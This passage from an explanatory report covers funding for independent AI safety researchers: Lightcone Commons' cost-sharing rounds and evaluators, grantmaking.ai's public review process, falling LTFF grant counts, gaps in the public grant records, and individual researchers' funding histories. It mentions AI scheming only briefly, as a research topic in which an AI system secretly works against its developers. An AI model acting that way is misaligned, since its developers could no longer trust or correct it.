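If A leaves, this project loses nothing, but B has $25,000 less for everything else on its list. That loss falls on the last project B would have funded, which might be six months' stipend for a researcher A had never considered. Projects that only A wanted would also lose their funding.

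Evaluators share costs in the same way. If one has $2 million to direct and another has $1 million, and both want to give a researcher $60,000, the first contributes $40,000 and the second $20,000. Each then has more left for other projects than if they had funded the researcher alone, so Habryka advises evaluators to rank many more projects than their own budgets could cover.

The rule does not entirely stop donors from relying on others to fund projects they also value. In the example, A could drop the project from its list, knowing that B would pay the full $150,000, and spend the $25,000 on something only A likes. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes the algorithm as imperfect but "*good enough*". By default, all funders and other evaluators can see an evaluator's rankings, which makes it harder for an evaluator to hide this tactic.

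If any funder changes their budget or list at the end of a round, the others can respond. The round closes only when every funder approves their final grants. If the funders keep reacting to each other's changes without settling, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Each funder then promises to pay within two months. Lightcone bars anyone who breaks this promise from all later rounds and tries to find replacement donors for the affected projects.

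### Waiting for a decision

The first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone planned to announce its recommendations by about 23 October. Someone who applied a day late could expect an answer in about five months, around 23 January 2027. The median LTFF applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days. For researchers used to the LTFF, that is a better comparison than the average wait for a charitable grant, which Lightcone Commons puts at more than six months.

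One commenter complained that the platform would be slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round needed such an early deadline, and that later decisions would take about two months on average. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average to two or three weeks. He said he would be surprised if Lightcone Commons did not end up the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin.

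For urgent projects, a funder can give a trusted person a budget for direct grants. These work much like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants. Suppose one of these grantors gives a researcher $20,000 in November, and the January round awards her $60,000. She receives the remaining $40,000, and $20,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards her nothing, the grantor has $20,000 less to give other people. Lightcone encourages funders to refund part of that $20,000 if the project narrowly missed getting funded.

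Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money through direct grants within one or two weeks of applying, though he warned that there would be few such grants in the first round. Applicants can enter the full round without one, so a researcher whom no grantor knows can still be considered. At SFF, by contrast, nearly every evaluated application has had a speculation grant.

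### The first round

Funders had settled the first round's grants by November, according to Lightcone Commons. At the launch, Habryka had expected them to give $15 million to $25 million and had published a tentative list of what each might contribute:

| Funder | Tentative contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| An anonymous donor | $3M or more |
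| Another anonymous donor | $2M or more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| ARM Fund | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |
| Total | about $24.3M |

Funders could still withdraw these offers, and the two largest were linked. Without Moskovitz, the other donors' minimum contributions came to only $9.3 million, too little to meet Tallinn's condition. Losing Moskovitz's $5 million could therefore have cost the round $15 million. Moskovitz was considering $10 million over the first year, but only if the first round went well.

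For an independent researcher, the chance to reach the anonymous donors matters more than filling in fewer forms, because a researcher cannot apply directly to a donor whose name they don't know. These donors planned to give at least $5 million in total, about as much as the LTFF paid out in the eleven months to March 2024.

The share of a round that goes to individuals depends on whose grantmaking habits the evaluators and funders follow. In SFF's main round of 2026, about 1% went to named alignment researchers. At that rate, they would receive $200,000 of a $20 million round, enough for about five grants of the LTFF's average size. The LTFF and the ARM Fund could make about 100 such grants if they spent their whole $4 million on them.

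Some successful applicants may not have been paid by early December. Habryka expected most to be paid within a month of the announcement, but said payments outside the United States could take longer. If funders locked in their grants on 23 October, they had until about 23 December to pay.

### A few evaluators for many donors

Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round, including himself and Caleb Parikh, both from the LTFF. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The others were Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. He also hoped to recruit ten more people, including Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, but none had agreed.

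This group probably suited some theorists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had once paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend, and a mathematician studying agency might find a better-informed reader there than among the staff running Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Evaluators can also concentrate on subjects they know. In SFF's 2026 round, Mowshowitz had more than 200 applications to consider, and SFF asks its recommenders for about 30 hours, which allows roughly nine minutes per application. On Lightcone Commons, he planned to skip anything outside his main interests.

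But if every evaluator skips a subject, an applicant in that field may get no careful reading after the staff's first look. Lightcone expected thousands of applications, so evaluators will presumably use the star ratings to decide what to read. One commenter asked whether staff would judge only an application's clarity and completeness, or whether their own views of its likely impact would influence who got funded. Either way, a low first rating could matter a great deal for an applicant the evaluators didn't know.

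A shared evaluator can also spread one mistake across several donors. Suppose three funders each have a 50% chance of overlooking a good project. If they judge separately, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If all three follow one evaluator who is equally likely to overlook it, the chance is 50%. Real funders are somewhere in between, since even without a platform they talk to each other and ask the same people for references.

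Habryka's answer is to let funders bring in their own evaluators and watch evaluators debate before deciding whom to trust. Evaluators do not have to attend meetings or agree with each other. This protects applicants only if funders choose different evaluators. Habryka personally selects the other evaluators, and he expects new funders to give less money to pseudonymous evaluators. Well-known writers therefore have an advantage even if they are no better at judging an independent researcher's proposal.

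Evaluators can also help attract donors. In *Giving Tuesday* on 1 December, Mowshowitz (2026) promised readers advice on where to give, focused on Lightcone Commons, in place of his yearly charity guide, which he had not had time to update. Evaluators can earn 2% of any money directed through them, so they have a financial reason to promote the platform, though they may also believe it is the best place to give.

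In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried about conflicts of interest that are harder to measure. He had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors in 2022, and that one regrantor favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and concern an earlier system, but Lightcone's evaluators also come from a small social world. Young wanted stricter disclosure, perhaps with betting markets on which evaluators would fail to declare an important conflict. He also wanted someone to fund investigations of Lightcone Commons, SFF and Coefficient Giving, even if the findings were uncomfortable.

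Austin Chen replied that the big mistakes in 2022 were mostly failures to do good things. The Future Fund had kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting relationships in the community. Chen respected that reason but doubted that the secrecy had worked. Manifund names its regrantors, which helps researchers find someone to approach but also makes it easier to seek grants through flattery.

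### The grantmaking.ai round

The organisers of grantmaking.ai wanted to make more of the grantmaking process public. Anton Makiievskyi put up $1 million for projects that reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Grants were to be between $5,000 and $50,000. The organisers thought large funders often find grants this small too expensive to assess.

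Individuals could apply without a charity or company behind them because Manifund handled the payments. The round was open to career changes and exploratory work if the applicant's earlier achievements justified them.

Three people reviewed the applications. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, asked for critiques, tests of AI systems and odd ideas that might turn out to be good. Marcus Abramovitch is a trader and forecaster who has given more than $1.5 million to charity. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, the programme for aspiring alignment researchers. He probably knew some applicants' work from there, which could help him judge it quickly but could also put applicants he had never met at a disadvantage.

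People who applied by 13 July would get priority, and the organisers aimed to decide by 28 July, much faster than in Lightcone's first round. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, leaving $900,000 for the main grants. That would fund 18 grants at the $50,000 maximum or 180 at the $5,000 minimum. If the round went well, they hoped to distribute about $1 million a month, roughly twice the LTFF's monthly payout in 2023–24. The money for this still had to come from other donors.

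One person who volunteered on AI safety projects alongside a full-time job said they had no use for $5,000 but would leave the job if donors together promised enough to live on. They asked for a way for several donors to make pledges that depended on each other. An organiser advised applicants in this position to set a minimum, such as $30,000 for six months, and accept nothing less. That would protect them from quitting with only part of the money, but it would not let donors link their pledges.

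### Judging applicants in public

Anyone could read and comment on most of each grantmaking.ai application, though applicants could keep some sensitive details private. Readers could point out a flaw that three reviewers had missed, or vouch for a researcher none of them knew. Commenters could also win money to give away by showing good judgement, which might ease the shortage of grantmakers.

Public comments risk turning grantmaking into a popularity contest. One reader of the launch announcement warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or favour names they recognised. The reader suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately, then checking how they changed after the discussion. An organiser agreed with the concern. The team had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it for the first round, and might try it later.

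Public criticism can hurt an independent researcher more than an organisation. A harsh comment on an early proposal might turn up when the researcher later applies for a job. Applicants who already have a job may not want their employer to know that they hope to leave. Successful applicants also had to publish a progress report every quarter, even if their project was going badly, but the reports would give the next funder a record of their work.

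Applications on Lightcone Commons are less exposed but not confidential. According to its application page, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can read applications by default, may consult outsiders, and may reveal publicly that someone applied. Evaluators can publish their rankings, including how much of each recommendation donors funded. Applicants can leave out sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

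On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can share their assessments with everyone on the platform except applicants, so an applicant may never see the most damaging criticism. Evaluators in later rounds can also read old comments if the writer made them widely visible. A mistaken remark could therefore affect a researcher's applications in several rounds without the researcher having a chance to correct it. On grantmaking.ai, the researcher could reply to a public comment.

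Chen had a broader proposal for serious allegations, an "AI safety court" that would hear disputes, publish its decisions and reasons, and be much easier to use than the ordinary courts. It might help someone whose reputation had suffered across several funders, but it would do little for an applicant whose research an evaluator had misunderstood.

### No veto, but some limits on payment

No funder or evaluator on Lightcone Commons can block another's grant. If Moskovitz considers a proposal too controversial, Tallinn or an anonymous donor can still pay for it. Habryka wants people with very different beliefs to criticise each other's plans and still share costs where they agree. The disadvantage is that one enthusiastic donor can fund a project everyone else considers harmful.

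Lightcone can still refuse to handle a payment, and some grants may be illegal for it to make. An organisation with charitable status can usually take the donor's money directly. A researcher without such an organisation may depend on Lightcone's fiscal sponsorship or a contract with its company, so a refusal could stop the grant unless the donor can pay the researcher another way.

A commenter in India questioned whether the country needed to be on Habryka's list of places that are almost impossible to pay. Indian law restricts foreign charitable contributions, but the commenter pointed out that it treats payments for services in the ordinary course of business differently. Someone who already does paid research for foreign clients might therefore be able to sign a research contract with Lightcone's company instead of a charitable grant agreement.

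Habryka thought this was a fair point. Most of his experience was with grants, and paying for services might be much easier. He promised to look into it and consider relaxing the restriction. Lightcone Commons still warns applicants in India and Russia on its application page that it probably cannot pay them.

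## How prospects changed for researchers without an employer

Individuals could apply to more funders in late 2026 than in 2023, and some of those funders answered within two weeks. But most of the new programmes pay people to enter AI safety or start a project. The LTFF, which had supported some researchers with one stipend after another, had almost stopped making grants well before it closed.

### Counting the grants

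The LTFF made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, according to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. It made 141 in the eleven months to March 2024. Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 20 in 2025, worth $1.16 million. That is fewer than two a month, down from about 20 a month in the year to March 2023. The bulletin counts 13 more in the first half of 2026.

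Those totals include organisations and people working on other subjects. The table below counts only grants that, judging by their descriptions, paid an individual or a few collaborators for technical alignment research. It leaves out grants for degrees, training, equipment and events. The 2022 figures come from the dated list in Bergal and colleagues' report, and the regranting figures come from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

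| Period | Source | Number | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2022 | LTFF | 19 | $30,000 | $0.81M |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | about 25 | $60,000 | $2.0M |
| 2024 | SFF | 1 | $103,000 | $0.10M |
| 2025 | SFF | 4 | $244,000 | $1.28M |
| April–December 2025 | Manifund regrantors | about 13 projects | $10,000 | $0.16M |
| January–June 2026 | Manifund regrantors | about 9 projects | $7,000 | $0.09M |
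| 2026, main round | SFF | 3 | $207,000 | $0.73M |

The rows cover different months, so they do not add up to yearly totals, but they allow a rough comparison. At its pace in early 2022, the LTFF alone would have made about 45 such grants that year. In 2025 it made 20 grants for all purposes, so even if all 20 had gone to alignment researchers, the number would have fallen by more than half. Open Philanthropy may have made up some of the difference, since individuals could apply to its 2025 call, but it is not clear how many received money.

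Grant sizes also changed. SFF gave a few established people enough money to last a year or more, while Manifund's regrantors mostly made grants that would cover some computing or a month's rent. The larger exceptions included $40,000 for a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" and $32,000 for someone spending three months moving into AI safety research and software engineering.

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, started filling this gap in 2026. By 1 November it had made 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000, nearly all since the programme opened in May. That is roughly 16 a month, more than the LTFF's 13 a month for all purposes in 2023–24. BlueDot had also made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. Both programmes cover biosecurity as well as AI safety, and a career transition can lead to a job in policy or operations, so these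 are not counts of alignment researchers.

BlueDot also adds less than it seems to, because in September 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its own career development programme to new applicants and handed it over to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Previously, people changing careers could apply to both.

### What the records leave out

Some grants are never made public. Of the LTFF's 327 grantees in 2022 and early 2023, 52 asked the fund not to report their grants, which were worth $1.41 million. Another 13 grantees did the same in the following eleven months, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of the fund's managers suspected that some people, especially those early in their careers, did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. If so, the missing grants are concentrated among the people this comparison is about.

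Other grants appear late or under another name. The LTFF's recorded total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks when EA Funds added seven older grants. EA Funds' chart still shows 18 grants for that year, while the public database lists 13. Over the fund's history, the database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million. For 2025, however, the chart and the database match, so the fall to 20 grants is probably real.

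Payments through charities can hide funding for individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sends David Lorell's money to Lightcone and splits the Eisenstat programme's grant between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro. A count by receiving charity would therefore show no individuals among these grants.

Websites that combine the funders' records have the same gaps. The *EA Grants Database*, launched in February 2026, uses only data that funders already publish. Manifund's Trace adds rough estimates, which it labels as such. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants. By November, Trace listed $3.5 billion across 4,900 grants, though some of the increase probably comes from better coverage.

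Trace covers large organisations better than individuals. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the investor JueYan Zhang runs to support urgent projects, reports making over 150 grants since 2023, but Trace has 49 records for it. Those records itemise only 9% of the estimated $47 million. More than a hundred of the fund's grants are missing, and any of them could have gone to an individual researcher.

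*Historical EA funding data* (2025), compiled by Jacco Rubens, showed effective altruist funding falling steadily since the FTX collapse, but its figure for 2025 depended on incomplete records. Rubens combined the grant databases of EA Funds, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and SFF, added summary figures for animal charities, removed duplicate grants and adjusted for inflation. He estimated the 2025 total by scaling up the months that looked complete. For example, he doubled GiveWell's figures because its records seemed complete to the end of June.

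Readers soon pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million in 2025, $155 million more than Rubens had estimated, and that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its spending that year on global catastrophic risks. Rubens improved both figures, added two large funders he had left out, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, and withdrew his conclusion that funding was declining overall. He also warned that his new figures for 2024 and 2025 were much less comparable with earlier years, because only they included the two extra funders and grants missing from the databases. His data therefore cannot show how much funding grew, either.

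Even perfect totals would say little about individuals. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution equals more than 2,600 grants of $60,000.

### One applicant at four dates

Suppose Maya has finished a training programme and has a strong reference from her mentor. She wants $60,000 to study deception in language models independently for six months. Her plan and qualifications are the same each time she applies.

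| | 2022 | Late 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders open to her | LTFF; Future Fund regrantors until November | LTFF; Manifund regrantors | Open Philanthropy; Manifund; SFF; LTFF for part of the year | BlueDot; Transformative AI Fund; GTR AI Safety Fund; Lightcone Commons; Manifund; SFF |
| Known success rate | 37% at the LTFF | 19% at the LTFF | None published | None for these; 6% in grantmaking.ai's round |
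| Wait | Median of 29 days at the LTFF | Four months for at least one LTFF applicant that year | Six weeks for a career grant; up to four months for a research grant | 12 days on average at BlueDot; 6–8 weeks at the Transformative AI Fund |
| Legal form | None needed at the LTFF | None needed at the LTFF or Manifund | None needed for a career grant; sponsor or company for SFF | None needed at BlueDot or Manifund; sponsor or company for SFF |
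| Chance of renewal | Good after strong results | Lower, because the bar had risen | Poor at the LTFF; career grants are meant to lead to a job | No track record yet at the new funds |

In 2022 Maya's request would have been about twice the median for such work, but within the LTFF's pay rules if she had good prospects in industry. Her $60,000 for six months equals $120,000 a year, which is 70% of an industry salary of about $171,000. With the extra 20–40% that Oliver Habryka favoured for self-employed people, an industry salary of $122,000 to $143,000 would have been enough to justify her request. Applicants typically waited a month, though a few waited much longer. Bergal gave the fund's mean response time across its whole history as 54 days.

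By late 2023 the same application would have faced the LTFF's highest funding bar. Maya resembles the borderline applicants Linchuan Zhang described that summer, so the fund would probably have turned her down. Lightspeed might have suited her better, since its median award for alignment work was exactly $60,000, but the programme did not run again.

In 2025, Maya's options depended on the month. Before 15 April, she could have applied to Open Philanthropy's research call, where $60,000 was close to the bottom of the usual range. Later, she could have presented her project as a career change and applied for a career grant. Manifund's regrantors gave an average of about $14,000 per grant between April 2025 and June 2026, so she would have needed grants from four or five of them to raise $60,000. Anthropic's fellowship paid $2,100 a week, or about $54,600 over six months, plus computing costs.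 For many people in Maya's position, the fellowship was the better offer, provided the company wanted to supervise the project.

In late 2026, BlueDot seems to suit Maya well. Its average career transition grant is almost exactly the amount she wants, and it decides in 12 days on average. But if she had already worked on alignment for a year, she would find it harder to describe her next six months as a transition. In that case the Transformative AI Fund might support her, though it had published no grants by 1 November. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September with €50 million over three to seven years, backs individuals at any stage and aims to respond within 21 days. It is too new for anyone to know how often it approves applications.

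Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute about $45 million, around twice the original estimate. It planned to close its second round in mid-December and stop taking applications three weeks earlier, so an application sent in early December would have to wait for the third round. Manifund's Falcon Fund promises decisions in about a week on grants that are mostly between $25,000 and $150,000. Its renewed call was for only $500,000, enough for eight requests like Maya's.

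The few success rates available from 2026 are discouraging. The grantmaking.ai round funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of about $30,000, although its reviewers endorsed 91. Excluding the 143 applications that the organisers screened out, 7.5% succeeded, compared with 23.7% at the LTFF in 2023–24 after desk rejections. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Both rounds were small and easy to apply to, so BlueDot's rate could be much higher. Still, with so many people applying for small grants, more funders do not necessarily mean better odds.

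### Four funding histories

An established theorist could raise substantial funding but also lose it suddenly, as John Wentworth's case shows. He expected about $90,000 in 2021, later received a $180,000 grant from the LTFF, and in 2025 was recommended for $258,000 by SFF. SFF recommended him again in 2026 but withdrew the recommendation on 3 October because it found some of his public statements objectionable, according to the funder bulletin. He had already received a speculation grant, but SFF's funders would not pay the rest.

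Vanessa Kosoy moved from a personal stipend to running a small organisation, while continuing her mathematical programme. The LTFF gave her $100,000 over two years, after a similar grant in late 2020. By 2025 SFF was recommending $140,000 for the laboratory she had founded, which is more per year than the LTFF had provided but also has to support other people's work.

Logan Smith's experiments on language models had the steadiest support of the four. The LTFF paid him a stipend every six months, for a total of about $160,000 over two years. It also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the group's paper on interpretable features. Zhang believed Anthropic had hired researchers from this area but did not name them, so Smith may not have been one of them. After the fund raised its standards for proposals like Smith's, applicants had a harder time getting a stipend but a better chance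 of getting a job.

Marius Hobbhahn went from receiving grants to making them. In February 2022 the LTFF gave him about $30,000 for AI safety research, and in May another $50,000 to test a programme to help promising people enter the field faster. By 2025 he was at Apollo Research and had become a regrantor, according to Manifund's announcement for that year. He paid someone $20,000 to spend three months contributing to Inspect, software for testing AI models. He had wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. But that December he gave $25,000, about half his remaining budget, to Lightcone, and wrote that this was not the kind of grant he had planned to make.

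All four kept working on AI safety long enough to leave a public record. People who gave up after one rejection rarely leave one, although rmoehn did write about leaving alignment after four years. These histories probably make independent research look like a safer career than it was.

### Are fewer solo grants a loss?

Defenders of solo grants point to work that no employer was asking for, and their best example is Alexander Turner. The LTFF gave him about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, then approved $220,000 for a full year. Habryka recommended that last grant even though he disagreed with Turner's research direction. Some of that research might not have happened if Turner had needed a manager who agreed with his plans.

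Turner's record also shows how quickly a successful solo researcher can gain colleagues. Early stipends let him show what he could do before he had a team. In 2023 the LTFF gave $115,411 to a team he led, studying how to steer a language model by changing its internal activity. The money covered five people, including their travel and office space.

Critics of solo grants worry about isolation and weak feedback. Thomas Larsen, another LTFF manager, thought people usually got more done in an organisation. His colleagues made a similar judgement about Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explained in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that the managers thought a master's degree was easier on people than independent research, because universities offer more social support and mental health protection.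 They accepted that he might get less mentoring in alignment. Mukobi reported several publications and offers from four of the six doctoral programmes he had applied to, and he did not need the whole grant because he graduated early.

That is a good outcome, but Mukobi was already a strong student with research experience, and he might have done just as well alone. Any comparison between organisations and independent researchers has the same problem, because organisations can choose whom to hire.

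Smith's work on interpretable features can be compared more closely with Anthropic's. Independent researchers had reached much the same idea on modest stipends, but the senior researcher who rated Anthropic's version higher thought only Anthropic's paper had strong enough evidence to justify others building on it. If that is right, the independent researchers had the ideas but lacked the means to test them thoroughly. Computing credits or a larger team could have helped.

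The most striking success among organisations is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as proof that regranting works, but it is an appeal for donations, so Manifund had every reason to pick its best case. The merger is good evidence that a small early grant can help start an important organisation, but it doesn't show how the same people would have done on individual stipends.

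There is much less evidence about ordinary grants. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report, a reader asked how many recipients of training grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund had little long-term data because it had been making such grants for only a year or two. Internal checks suggested that the grants were often useful. When another commenter pointed out that the first training grant dated from 2019, the manager conceded that the fund had started making them in large numbers only more recently. The managers hoped to publish a review, mostly with outside evaluators, but none seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

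The loss of first stipends probably matters less than it did in 2023, since BlueDot and the company fellowships now support many beginners, often with more supervision. Renewals are harder to replace. Kosoy's programme and Turner's early work both needed several years of support from funders who were unsure about the work, and none of the new funds is old enough to have backed uncertain work for that long.

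The LTFF's old application scores could help settle the argument. Its bar for funding rose from 2.5 to 2.9 in the summer of 2023, so an applicant who scored 2.7 would normally have received a stipend that spring but not in August. If EA Funds still has those records, someone could find out whether the stipends made a difference by comparing what applicants who scored between the two bars before and after the change are doing now.
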